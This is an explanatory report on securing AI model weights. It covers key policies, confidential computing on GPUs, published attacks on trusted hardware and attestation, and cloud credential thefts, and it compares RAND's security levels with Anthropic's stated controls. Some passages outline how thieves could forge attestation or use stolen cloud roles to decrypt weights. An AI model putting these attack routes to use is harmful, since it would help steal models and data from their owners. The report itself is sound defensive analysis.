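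Every new version of the program has a new measurement, so someone has to keep the right to edit the key policy. Alternatively, the policy can accept any program signed with the developer's certificate. The company then rarely has to edit the policy, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve a program that copies the weights out.

Most of these attacks require control of the host, the key policy or the signing key. A thief who has only a role's credentials can exploit only one of the mistakes, a leftover permission such as the root statement. That mistake is also the easiest to make, because the root statement is there by default.

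### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include them. In current systems, an Intel or AMD processor runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory to keep the server's operator and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among virtual machines) from reading it. Intel calls its technology TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. The virtual machine then uses an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

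NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how such a machine gets the key to a model:

1. Software in the virtual machine contacts a key broker, which plays the part of Amazon's key service.
2. The software collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. An attestation service compares the evidence with measurements of approved hardware and software.
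4. If they match, the broker sends the key, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The broker has to check both the processor and the GPU, because a genuine confidential virtual machine could otherwise send the weights to an ordinary GPU whose memory the operator can read. Intel's attestation service checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

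The virtual machine encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes hardware firewalls that keep the host out of this region. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, explain that the GPU's memory relies on the firewall and is not itself encrypted, although NVIDIA describes models as cryptographically protected throughout execution. The weights are therefore in plaintext while the GPU uses them. Outsiders can examine only part of this design. NVIDIA has published the source code of only one component, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on informed guesses for some of the others.

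### Who may see the weights

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party should and shouldn't have access to when a model provider's weights run on someone else's machines.

| Party | Responsibility | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defines the approved program and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's stored data and logs |
| Customer | Decides what data may enter the system and what it may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
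| Operator of the machines | Keeps the machines running | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Application developer | Handles users' requests and permissions | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | Maintains the list of approved measurements and releases keys | Administration of the machines, by default |

In this design, nobody needs to see the weights after the provider encrypts them. The key-release authority doesn't see them, but its administrator could add the measurement of a program that prints them to the approved list. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats it does not cover, along with flawed inference code, side channels, physical attacks, and a malicious system image from the model provider.

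An AI company that runs its own model on its own servers fills most of these roles itself. The hardware can still separate them, but only if the company puts different people in charge of the key broker and the servers. If one administrator controls both, an attacker who steals that person's credentials can approve a new program and run it.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and then off. Yin and Wang did the same on the later B300 GPUs. Both pairs work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, although they also published some high figures.

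| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5 per cent |
| The same model on eight B200s, tuned software | About 3 per cent |
| One B200, unmodified software in a slow mode | 35 to 39 per cent |
| Training on eight B200s | 10 to 13 per cent |
| 27-billion-parameter model on one B300, default settings | About 21 per cent |
| The same model on one B300, one setting changed | About 9 per cent |

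The GPU calculates at almost its normal speed, and the delays arise when the virtual machine sends it commands and data. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In a test that sent about 181 commands per step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4 per cent longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on an older GPU that also traced much of the overhead to transfers. According to Yin and Wang, the relative loss has grown with newer hardware because GPUs have become faster and the protected link has not.

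NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance with no code changes. The measurements support the performance claim for well-tuned software, but software with default settings lost far more performance, so there is less support for the claim that no code needs to change. NVIDIA also disables detailed profiling in protected mode to prevent data leaks, which leaves engineers without some of their usual tools.

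Starting a model can be slow. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model with 59 GiB of weights in 287 seconds using the standard software and in about 8 seconds using their own. If loading time is proportional to size, the two-terabyte checkpoint would take about two and a half hours with the standard software and under five minutes with theirs. Loading onto several GPUs at once should be faster.

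### Models that need many GPUs

A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB of GPU memory, 288 GB on each GPU, so the two-terabyte checkpoint would just fit. The GPUs then have to exchange data constantly. NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation handled this by giving one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. On the B300, an operator can divide the eight GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight, with encrypted links inside each group.

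Yin and Wang ran two such groups side by side for separate customers and moved data between two GPUs at 510 GB a second. A software bug kept them from testing all eight GPUs together, but Asad and Grunseid served and trained models on eight B200s. On the B300, the customer can't yet use attestation to check the program that sets up the links between GPUs, which runs on the host, or the routes it has set.

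Training a trillion-parameter model normally takes many servers. Neither pair measured protected work across several servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect protecting such work to be harder. NVIDIA claims its newer Rubin system protects 72 GPUs as a single unit. That would be plenty for serving one copy of the model but few for training it.

### Who already protects weights this way

NVIDIA names two deployments that protect proprietary weights. Dell and SpaceXAI use its Blackwell GPUs to run models on customers' premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models. NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and its statements come without machine counts or independent verification. It also says its GPUs will support Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but that system is mainly meant to keep users' requests private.

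NVIDIA offers AI labs a product called Confidential Bare Metal, in which the lab runs and verifies dedicated machines in a building someone else owns. NVIDIA does not name any lab that uses it in its description of the product. Red Hat's similar system was still in development in October 2025.

The named deployments show that model owners rely on the technology when they send a copy of a model to a place they don't control. They are weaker evidence that the technology can protect a lab's weights from thieves who take over its staff's identities. To get that protection, the lab would have to move every program that reads the weights into protected memory, including those its researchers use for experiments.

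### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers broke the protection of Intel's and AMD's processors several times in 2025 and 2026, with different kinds of access.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to older DDR4 memory | The content of some predictable data, worked out from encrypted memory traffic |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to DDR4 memory | The ability to tamper with protected memory |
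| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to current DDR5 memory | Keys that sign attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access to DDR5 memory, and control of the host's software | On Intel, the contents of protected memory and forged attestation |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Processor data and a disk-encryption key from an AMD virtual machine |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | The contents of protected memory on AMD, and forged attestation |

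The first four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail exploits the processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data can produce the same ciphertext again, so someone recording the traffic can recognise it (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers used the stolen signing keys to run unprotected AI software that appeared to be protected.

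DDRop, an attack that uses parts costing $159, makes the processor read outdated data by discarding some writes to memory. The processor can verify that the old data is encrypted but not that it is current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), Intel's optional stronger mode blocks some of the attack's effects but not the forged attestation.

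AMD and Intel regard physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop. For that reason, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to fix TEE.fail, and Intel (2025) kept to the same position. According to SecurityWeek, both had also called physical attacks out of scope when they published security advisories on Battering RAM. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) object in *DDRop* that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the machines. They also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. The objection is strong for a customer who distrusts the provider, but matters less to a company that trusts its data centre's guards and worries mainly about stolen passwords.

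AMD treated Skyfall and Mior differently, because its design is meant to withstand a hostile hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD dates its first fixes to 12 August, and that it planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Since customers get these updates through the server makers, many machines are probably still vulnerable. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, but these were all on one processor model. To capture the disk key with Skyfall, the researchers altered their test machine to pause at the right moment, although they think a real attacker could succeed without this. *SKYFALL* describes the attacker as privileged software, and *Mior* (2026) calls its method software-only. An intruder who took over the operator's administrative systems might therefore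 be able to use either attack without entering the building.

A thief who has only a cloud role's credentials can't carry out any of these attacks. The role lets its holder send requests to S3 and the key service, but gives no control over the hypervisor, the firmware or the memory slots. On a rented server, the cloud provider controls those. When a company runs its own servers, its administrators control the hypervisor, so their credentials need at least as much protection as the key broker's.

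### Forged attestation from the thief's own server

Forged attestation could make remote theft possible again. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves, so that it passed as a trusted one. A thief could in principle buy an Intel server, attach an interposer at home, and send forged evidence to an AI company's key broker along with a role's stolen credentials. If the broker accepted the evidence, the thief would receive the model's key on a machine with no real protection and could decrypt a checkpoint copied from S3.

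Whether this works depends on the broker's rules. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor with the right measurement would release the key, but one that accepts only the company's own listed machines should refuse. For Mior, the broker can also require AMD's corrected firmware, but if the manufacturer doesn't intend to fix a physical attack, there is no corrected version to require. Amazon's enclaves are less exposed to this plan because a thief can normally rent a Nitro server but not take possession of it. Their users have to trust Amazon instead, since its hypervisor isolates the enclave and its system signs the measurement.

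SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness in connections that use attestation. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the user's software still treats it as the genuine one. The attestation evidence establishes which software is running but not which server it is running on. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems. Amazon's key service seems less exposed because it encrypts the data key to a public key inside the signed document, so a machine that only receives the reply can't decrypt it.

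### A flaw inside the approved program

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. An inference server accepts text from strangers, relies on a lot of third-party code, and holds the weights in readable form while it runs. If a flaw lets an outsider run commands inside the protected memory, the outsider can read whatever the program can, including the weights, users' conversations, and any data keys not yet erased.

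The hardware measures a program when it starts, so the measurement doesn't reveal a later intrusion. A flawed program has the same measurement before and after someone exploits it, so the key service will give it the key again at the next restart. If Capital One had protected its credit card applications this way, Thompson would have obtained only ciphertext with the copied credentials. But a flaw in the approved card software could still have exposed the same records.

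How much an intruder can take depends on the flaw. A flaw that leaks small pieces of memory might expose a 32-byte data key long before it exposed two terabytes of weights. The key would be enough for a thief who had already copied the encrypted checkpoint from S3. The program can reduce this danger by erasing each data key as soon as it has decrypted the file. An intruder who can run commands doesn't need the key, but still has to get the weights out through the network connections the company allows.

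Fixing a flaw in a program does not remove the old version from the key policy. Until someone deletes the old version's measurement, an attacker who controls a permitted host can start that version, let it fetch the key, and exploit the flaw. A policy that accepts every program with the developer's signature has the same problem while the signing certificate remains approved. To block the old version, the company has to replace the certificate or add a rule that lists the versions it still trusts.

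## Does a stolen identity usually carry the right to decrypt?

A separate key policy only stops a thief whose stolen identity has permission to access the storage but not to use the key. If such identities are rare, the specialists who rely on access control lose little by neglecting the key policy. If they are common, following Amazon's advice to put a second team in charge of the key would prevent many thefts. In the recent cases with a detailed public account, the thieves could generally read what they took, but published cases are a poor sample of stolen identities.

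### Five thefts through valid identities

The table compares thefts involving Snowflake, Beacon, Qubole and LiteLLM with the 2024 breach at Sisense. Snowflake runs databases for other companies, and Beacon keeps supporter records for British charities. Qubole is a data-processing platform, and LiteLLM is a free program that passes requests to AI models.

| Theft | Identity taken | Encryption in force | Did the key permission come with it? | What the thief read |
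|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Customers' usernames and passwords | Snowflake's default encryption | Users don't need one | Customers' database tables |
| Sisense, 2024 | A credential for the company's S3 buckets | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Several terabytes of customer data, including credentials |
| LiteLLM users, March 2026 | Cloud keys and other secrets from over 2,500 organisations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The secrets, then data from some AWS accounts |
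| Beacon, July 2026 | An AWS access key | Encryption at rest, type of key not stated in Beacon's updates | Yes, unless the data needed none | Probably the whole customer database |
| Qubole customers, October 2026 | Two Qubole identities that could take on customers' roles | Not disclosed | Yes for some stored passwords, not disclosed for files | S3 files, database backups, and about 100 passwords and keys |

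The Snowflake thieves logged in with passwords that malware had copied from people's computers. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, said about 165 organisations might be affected and found that the accounts it examined had not required a second login check. AT&T told investors that the thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. Snowflake encrypts all stored data and decrypts whatever it needs to answer a permitted query, so customers cannot separately deny an individual user permission to decrypt. A customer can add its own master key, but disabling that key locks everyone out, as on Google Cloud and Azure.

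The intruders at Sisense reportedly found a credential for the company's S3 buckets in its code repository. Krebs on Security's *Why CISA is Warning CISOs About a Breach at Sisense* questioned whether Sisense had ever encrypted the stolen files. It also reported that the files contained all the credentials customers used in their Sisense dashboards, which could be used for further thefts. Sisense could do little about this itself, because each customer had to replace its own credentials.

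The LiteLLM theft gave attackers identities on a larger scale. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, an open-source security scanner, and used it to reach LiteLLM and the systems that installed it. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Moves From OSS to AWS Environments* reports that the group used stolen credentials to enter AWS accounts and copy more data. Whether a key could decrypt anything depended on its owner's settings, and the published figures give the number of organisations and keys but not the keys' permissions.

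### What Beacon knew about its own theft

Beacon (2026) told its customers that it had encrypted the data at rest, but that because the thief had valid credentials, "downloads would have been decrypted by AWS". In an earlier update, Beacon had said only that it was "possible" the thief could decrypt the data before copying it.

The intrusion began at 01:20 on 27 July 2026 and lasted about an hour and a half. *Exposed AWS Access Key Linked to Data Breach* (Coker, 2026) reports that it affected about 1,500 charities, including hospices and support services for victims of crime. The records included names, contact details and donations, but no payment card details.

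Beacon could not tell from its logs which files the thief opened. It worked out the scale of the theft from AWS usage reports, which showed a jump in data transfer on 27 and 28 July. S3 does not log individual downloads unless the customer turns that on, but the key service logs each decryption it performs and normally records which file was involved. The lack of such records is weak evidence that Beacon used either S3's default encryption or intermediate keys, which leave fewer log entries. If Beacon used the default, the thief needed no key permission, and a customer-managed key might have made a difference.

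That would also have depended on what the stolen access key could do, which Beacon's updates do not specify. The company thinks the key leaked in JavaScript files that its build process had made public. *Public Disclosure of Security Breach* (2024) describes a similar accident at TinaCloud, which makes website-editing software. An automated build step copied AWS keys with root permissions into a public JavaScript file, and intruders used them to abuse the company's email service. Build systems often hold powerful keys because they have to install and change software across an account. If Beacon's access key had similar permissions to TinaCloud's, the intruders could probably have used it to decrypt data protected by a customer-managed key too.

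### The vendor that customers had forgotten

Qubole's customers had each created a role that Qubole could take on to process their data. In October 2026, a thief used Qubole's credentials to take on those roles. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), an investigation by the security firm Wiz, found that every attempt traced to the thief succeeded. The customers had followed Amazon's advice and required a code as well as the right identity, but the thief had the codes too.

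Most of these roles had no other activity that month. Sentra, the data security company that discovered the campaign, reports in *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that some companies had stopped using Qubole long before, yet its roles could still read nearly all the data the thief went after. Sentra gives the number of victims as both "dozens" and "more than a dozen". One customer lost millions of files, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments*.

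The thief listed the master keys in customers' accounts and read the keys' policies. Sentra also reports that the thief read decrypted entries from an AWS store for passwords and settings. That store checks whether a reader may use the master key before it decrypts an entry, so the roles evidently had permission to use the key for those entries.

While a customer still used Qubole, the role needed permission both to read the data and to decrypt it, so a key policy would have had to allow the role to decrypt. When the contract ended, the customer could have removed the role from the key policy, but could just as well have deleted the role. Having a separate team manage the keys would have given the company a second chance to remember to revoke access.

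A rule that allowed the role to be used only from Qubole's network addresses would have blocked the thief's requests, even for customers who still used the service. Those requests came from a rented server and a commercial service that hides addresses, never from Qubole's network. This favours the access-control view, but it assumes that a company that forgot about a role would have written a careful rule for it.

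### The thefts that never become news

Nearly all of these victims lost readable data, but that is partly because failed thefts are less likely to become public. If a key policy stops a thief, the company has little to announce. Breach-notification laws generally apply when someone obtains personal data, not when S3 returns an error, and the company may not even notice the error in its logs.

The size of this effect is easy to work out with a few assumptions. Among stolen identities with the storage permission, let p be the share that also have the key permission. Let a be the chance that a successful theft becomes public, and b the chance that a refused one does. The share of published cases in which the thief could decrypt is then:

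- s = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose half of successful thefts become public, but only one in a hundred attempts that fail because the stolen identity cannot decrypt. If 90 per cent of stolen identities can decrypt, they account for 99.8 per cent of public cases. If only 50 per cent can, they still account for 98 per cent. Five public cases, or even fifty, would hardly be enough to tell these situations apart, although a key policy would stop five times as many thieves in the second.

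Thieves add to the effect by choosing which identities to pursue. Rapid7, a security company, watched one group try to create a new user in every AWS account it entered. The group abandoned some of the accounts where its stolen identity lacked the right to do so. Those accounts would be missing from any list of data thefts, whether or not their key policies allowed the identity to decrypt.

The LastPass theft shows how breach statistics can miss a second barrier. S3 would not decrypt the backups without a key that LastPass supplied with each request, and the public learned of this barrier only because the intruder got past it. Published records also tend to omit how the data was encrypted. *aws customer security incidents*, ramimac's catalogue of breaches at AWS customers, lists how intruders got in and what they did, but has no column for how the victim had encrypted the data.

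### What leaked keys can do

A better sample would also include stolen identities that nobody had used successfully. The closest thing to one is in Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). The company collects AWS keys that people have accidentally published in code, software packages and AI training datasets. In August 2026 it retested 10,616 of them, and 9,308 still worked.

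Of the working keys, 7,590 belonged to identities created within an account. At least 976 of these had full administrator rights, and another 144 could change permissions throughout the account. The other 1,718 working keys were presumably root keys, which have unlimited rights. Under the default key policy, these three groups, which make up 30 per cent of the working keys, could decrypt with the account's master keys or give themselves permission to. AWS had noticed 929 of the leaks and restricted what those identities could do. Even if all 929 were in these three groups, the unrestricted keys in the groups would still make up about 20 per cent of the working keys.

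The true share could be much higher, because Truffle Security could read the permissions of only 1,157 of the 7,590 identities. Of those, 84 per cent were administrators, but that figure is too high for leaked keys in general, since administrators are more likely to be allowed to read their own permissions, as the company acknowledges. Its headline figure is that 768 of the 817 keys it identified as belonging to businesses had full control of an account. This figure is skewed in a similar way, because the company often identified businesses from contact details that only powerful keys can read.

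The sample also differs from the identities thieves value most. The typical account behind a leaked key had spent three cents in the previous month and probably belonged to an abandoned experiment. A bank is less likely to leave an administrator's key in public code, though 130 of the working keys were root keys for accounts that control all of an organisation's other accounts.

The leaked keys had a median age of five years, and old keys are also common among identities that have not leaked. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a survey of thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 30 per cent of AWS users with permanent access keys had a key more than three years old, up from 20 per cent in 2023. A permanent key that leaked in 2021 can still give access to an account today, whereas a role's temporary credentials would have expired within hours.

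Companies are also slowly adopting the controls that the access-control specialists recommend. Datadog found that 55 per cent restricted some AWS access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Most did so for individual buckets. Only 2.3 per cent used organisation-wide rules, which would also cover forgotten roles, and 0.4 per cent used a newer kind of rule that protects the data store instead of the role.

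Neither survey counts how many roles can decrypt with every key in their account. Turbot's *IAM principals should not have IAM inline policies that allow decryption actions* describes a standard automated check that AWS customers can use to find such roles. It flags any identity whose inline policy allows decryption with all master keys, which is enough to decrypt with those keys under the default key policy.

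### From a limited identity to an administrator

A thief can gain permissions beyond those of the stolen identity. In a case that the security company Sysdig published in February 2026, a thief found AWS credentials in publicly readable S3 buckets. Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes* says the identity could manage a service that runs small programs and had limited access to AI models. The thief failed to take on administrator roles, but then took on other existing roles.

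Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the thief had administrator rights within ten minutes and eventually controlled 19 identities. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the thief then copied data and used the victim's graphics processors. Counting the stolen identity's permissions at the moment of theft would have shown little access.

How often the key permission comes with a stolen identity therefore depends mostly on what the identity is for.

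| Stolen identity | Does it carry the key permission? | What a separate key policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Root user or administrator | Usually, and otherwise the thief can often obtain it | Little, unless the key is in another account |
| Application that reads the data | Yes, or the application would not work | Nothing |
| Vendor that processes the data | Yes, while the vendor does its work | Protection after the contract ends, if someone updates the policy |
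| Program with no need for the data, such as a firewall | Only through an overly broad rule | Protection against one mistaken storage permission |

The access-control specialists are probably right about the first three kinds, which seem to account for most of the recorded thefts. Amazon's advice applies mainly to the last, which probably includes Capital One's WAF role. Because refused thefts leave little trace, the separate policy is more useful than news reports suggest. It takes a company little effort where few programs need the data, because the list of permitted roles is short enough to check.

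### Thieves who encrypt the data themselves

Valid credentials also let a thief use storage encryption against the data's owner. In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported that a group it called Codefinger had encrypted victims' S3 files and demanded payment. The group used an S3 option that lets customers supply their own key with each request. S3 does not store these keys, so AWS could not recover the files.

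The group needed permission to read and write files. If the victim had stored them under a customer-managed key, S3 would have had to decrypt them before the group could read them, so the group would also have needed permission to decrypt with that key. Without it, a thief with write permission could still overwrite the files with meaningless data, but couldn't offer to restore them for a ransom. Earlier versions or backups that the stolen role can't delete protect against both ransom and destruction.

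AWS began switching this option off by default in April 2026. The ransom attacks are a likely reason, although AWS's *Security in Amazon S3* does not give one. Turning the option back on requires the right to change a bucket's encryption settings, which an ordinary application does not need. A thief with such an application's role can therefore no longer lock files this way in the buckets the change covers, but a thief with a storage administrator's role still could.

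Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, describes a broader pattern in which thieves use stolen identities to change encryption settings or destroy keys. This is a drawback of the separate key policy, because whoever takes over the key administrator's identity can lock the owner out of every file encrypted under that key. AWS limits the damage by waiting at least seven days before deleting a master key it generated, which gives an attentive owner time to cancel the deletion.

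### How AI adds to the supply of stolen credentials

In November 2026, an attacker used AI to collect credentials from web servers. *React2Keys*, an investigation by the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK, counted more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. The main run lasted ten days, according to *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The attacker exploited a flaw in widely used web software that its makers had fixed a year earlier. The attacker also watched public records of new websites and could probe a server within minutes of its going online (ThreatRoundup, *React2Keys*, 2026).

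IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the stolen data included temporary AWS credentials and equivalent Azure tokens. These belong to running applications. If an application reads encrypted files, its role has permission to read and decrypt them, so the thief does too. The attacker's software also connected directly to victims' databases, which would decrypt data for any permitted query.

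Malware on employees' computers is another large source of stolen credentials. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AWS credentials made up 46 per cent of the secrets found in data from infected machines. Criminals can rent the malware for a few hundred dollars a month, so this supply of credentials did not depend on AI.

AI has made it easier to find flaws in the applications that hold credentials. Datadog found that the median cloud service had 16 serious known vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from four in February, and attributes the rise to AI models that can find them. It cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5 per cent of cloud incidents in the first half of the year began with a software flaw. As this share grows, more thieves will have an application's role rather than a key left over from an old experiment.

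Attackers also use AI to carry out the later steps. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies serving AI developers that disclosed incidents in October, and links the incidents to attacks by AI agents. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), published three weeks later, reports very rapid growth in successful attacks of this kind. All three authors work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, but the nine companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

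Datadog warns that AI agents can now combine ordinary weaknesses, such as old access keys and overly broad permissions, into intrusions that last several days. The group that Rapid7 watched abandoned identities with few permissions, but a thief with such an agent has less reason to do so, because the agent can try each one and look for a route to a role that can decrypt. A key policy would then block more requests, but more thieves would keep going after the first refusal. They need to reach only one identity with both permissions, so the protection depends increasingly on how many such identities there are.

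## How many people and programs must read model weights in the clear?

At an AI company, most identities that can both fetch and decrypt the weights belong to programs that train, run or study the model. Few employees need to read the weights file, but thousands of servers may have to. A thief who takes control of the program on one of those servers can read the weights, no matter how the company stores its encryption keys.

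The American research institute RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which concluded that most uses of a model don't require free access to the weights file. Someone who only wants the model's answers can send questions to a server that holds the weights, and the company can program that server to return only the answers.

### Who uses the weights

The table separates what people need from what their programs need.

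| Use | What people need | What the program needs | Could a fixed, verified program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Progress figures and test results | To read and write all the weights | Partly, because engineers often change the code |
| Inference | The model's answers | To read the weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Use of the adjusted model | To read and write the weights | Mostly, if the company limits the options |
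| Evaluation | The model's answers | Usually only a connection to an inference server | Yes, and the testing program itself can change freely |
| Interpretability research | Freedom to examine the model's internals | To read the weights | Only for routine measurements |
| Service on a partner's cloud | For the partner's staff, only working machines | To read the weights | Yes, if the partner's hardware supports attestation |

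A training job has to read its own checkpoints after a crash. No engineer has to open them, so the company could allow only the training program to decrypt them. But engineers change training code often, and someone has to approve the new measurement each time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept this extra work for the most valuable models. Their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* confines training to "weight enclaves", isolated areas that run only tested and signed code and can be far larger than Amazon's enclaves.

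An inference server is the best candidate for a fixed program because it takes in text, returns text and does much the same work for every user. RAND recommends that the program decrypt the weights in protected memory and output only the model's response. If the two-terabyte checkpoint fills eight large GPUs, a company with 80,000 such GPUs has 10,000 readable copies in memory. The number of servers matters less with RAND's design, because one approved program can run on all of them.

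RAND suggests giving two functions, instead of the weight file, to researchers who fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). One function runs the model and returns the results of its last layer, and the other takes corrections to those results and works out the matching corrections to the input. The company has to choose such functions carefully, because someone could call a function that returns a single weight repeatedly until they had the whole file. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar danger with signed programs, in which a thief combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of the operations would release alone. They found no mechanism in current AI chips that prevents this.

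People who evaluate a model usually ask it questions and grade the answers, so they can use an ordinary inference server. Some tests involve retraining the model or inspecting its internal values, which requires the same access as fine-tuning or interpretability research.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. They constantly write new code and often can't say in advance which part of the model they will want to examine. According to RAND, popular software for this work gives the user all the weights. As alternatives, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a server that returns only a small amount of data, or having them work on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

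AI companies also sell access to their models through partners' clouds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the controls these partners must have, including code review by several people, audit logs and protections against insiders. Without protected memory, an administrator of the partner's machines could still read the weights. RAND is stricter and says a company defending against criminal groups should not give any third-party service access to its weights.

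### RAND's limits on readers

RAND sorts protection into five levels according to the attackers a company wants to stop. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Attackers | Main requirements for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, and access only for relevant staff |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, keys in a key management system, a watch on copies |
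| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central stores, restricted interfaces, a limited number of readers |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or special devices that never release the weights |

Encryption with a well-run key service only gets a company to level 2, which does not protect against insiders. Someone who steals an insider's identity can do much of what the insider can, so level 3 is the first to offer serious protection against the kind of theft Capital One suffered.

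At level 3, employees can't make their own copies of the weights. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Every full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND points out that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting researchers do most of the same work without access to the weights file.

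The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also wanted hardware that withstands physical attacks, which chip makers still do not promise. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor to isolate their memory. They advise AI companies to press chip makers for new security features now, since these take years to develop.

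RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time. It proposed a sealed device that would store the weights, run and fine-tune the model, and have no function for releasing them, but it knew of nobody who had built one. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also led the RAND study, calls for a national effort in the United States.

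### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires after a limited time.

Anthropic had also begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary, and expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed. It wrote that it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Its table of main security measures does not include confidential computing, but it also leaves out some other controls.

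Anthropic said these measures should protect the weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not claim protection from state agencies that target the company specifically, or from "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for these insiders too, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough. The number of people in this group therefore matters, and Anthropic did not publish it.

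Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including ISO 27001, for which auditors examined its general security practices, but the public cannot learn from them how many people can read the weights or how much data may leave each day. Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security, just above the 5 per cent that RAND suggests for level 3, but outsiders cannot check that figure either. Even attestation could not prove that the company has no unprotected copy elsewhere.

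*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives an outside estimate that leading AI companies are at roughly RAND's level 3. Anthropic's "level 3" is part of a separate scheme with its own requirements.

### Weights that have leaked

RAND counted one known leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in early 2023. Meta had sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, and a copy soon appeared on a public internet forum. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed copy of an older model.

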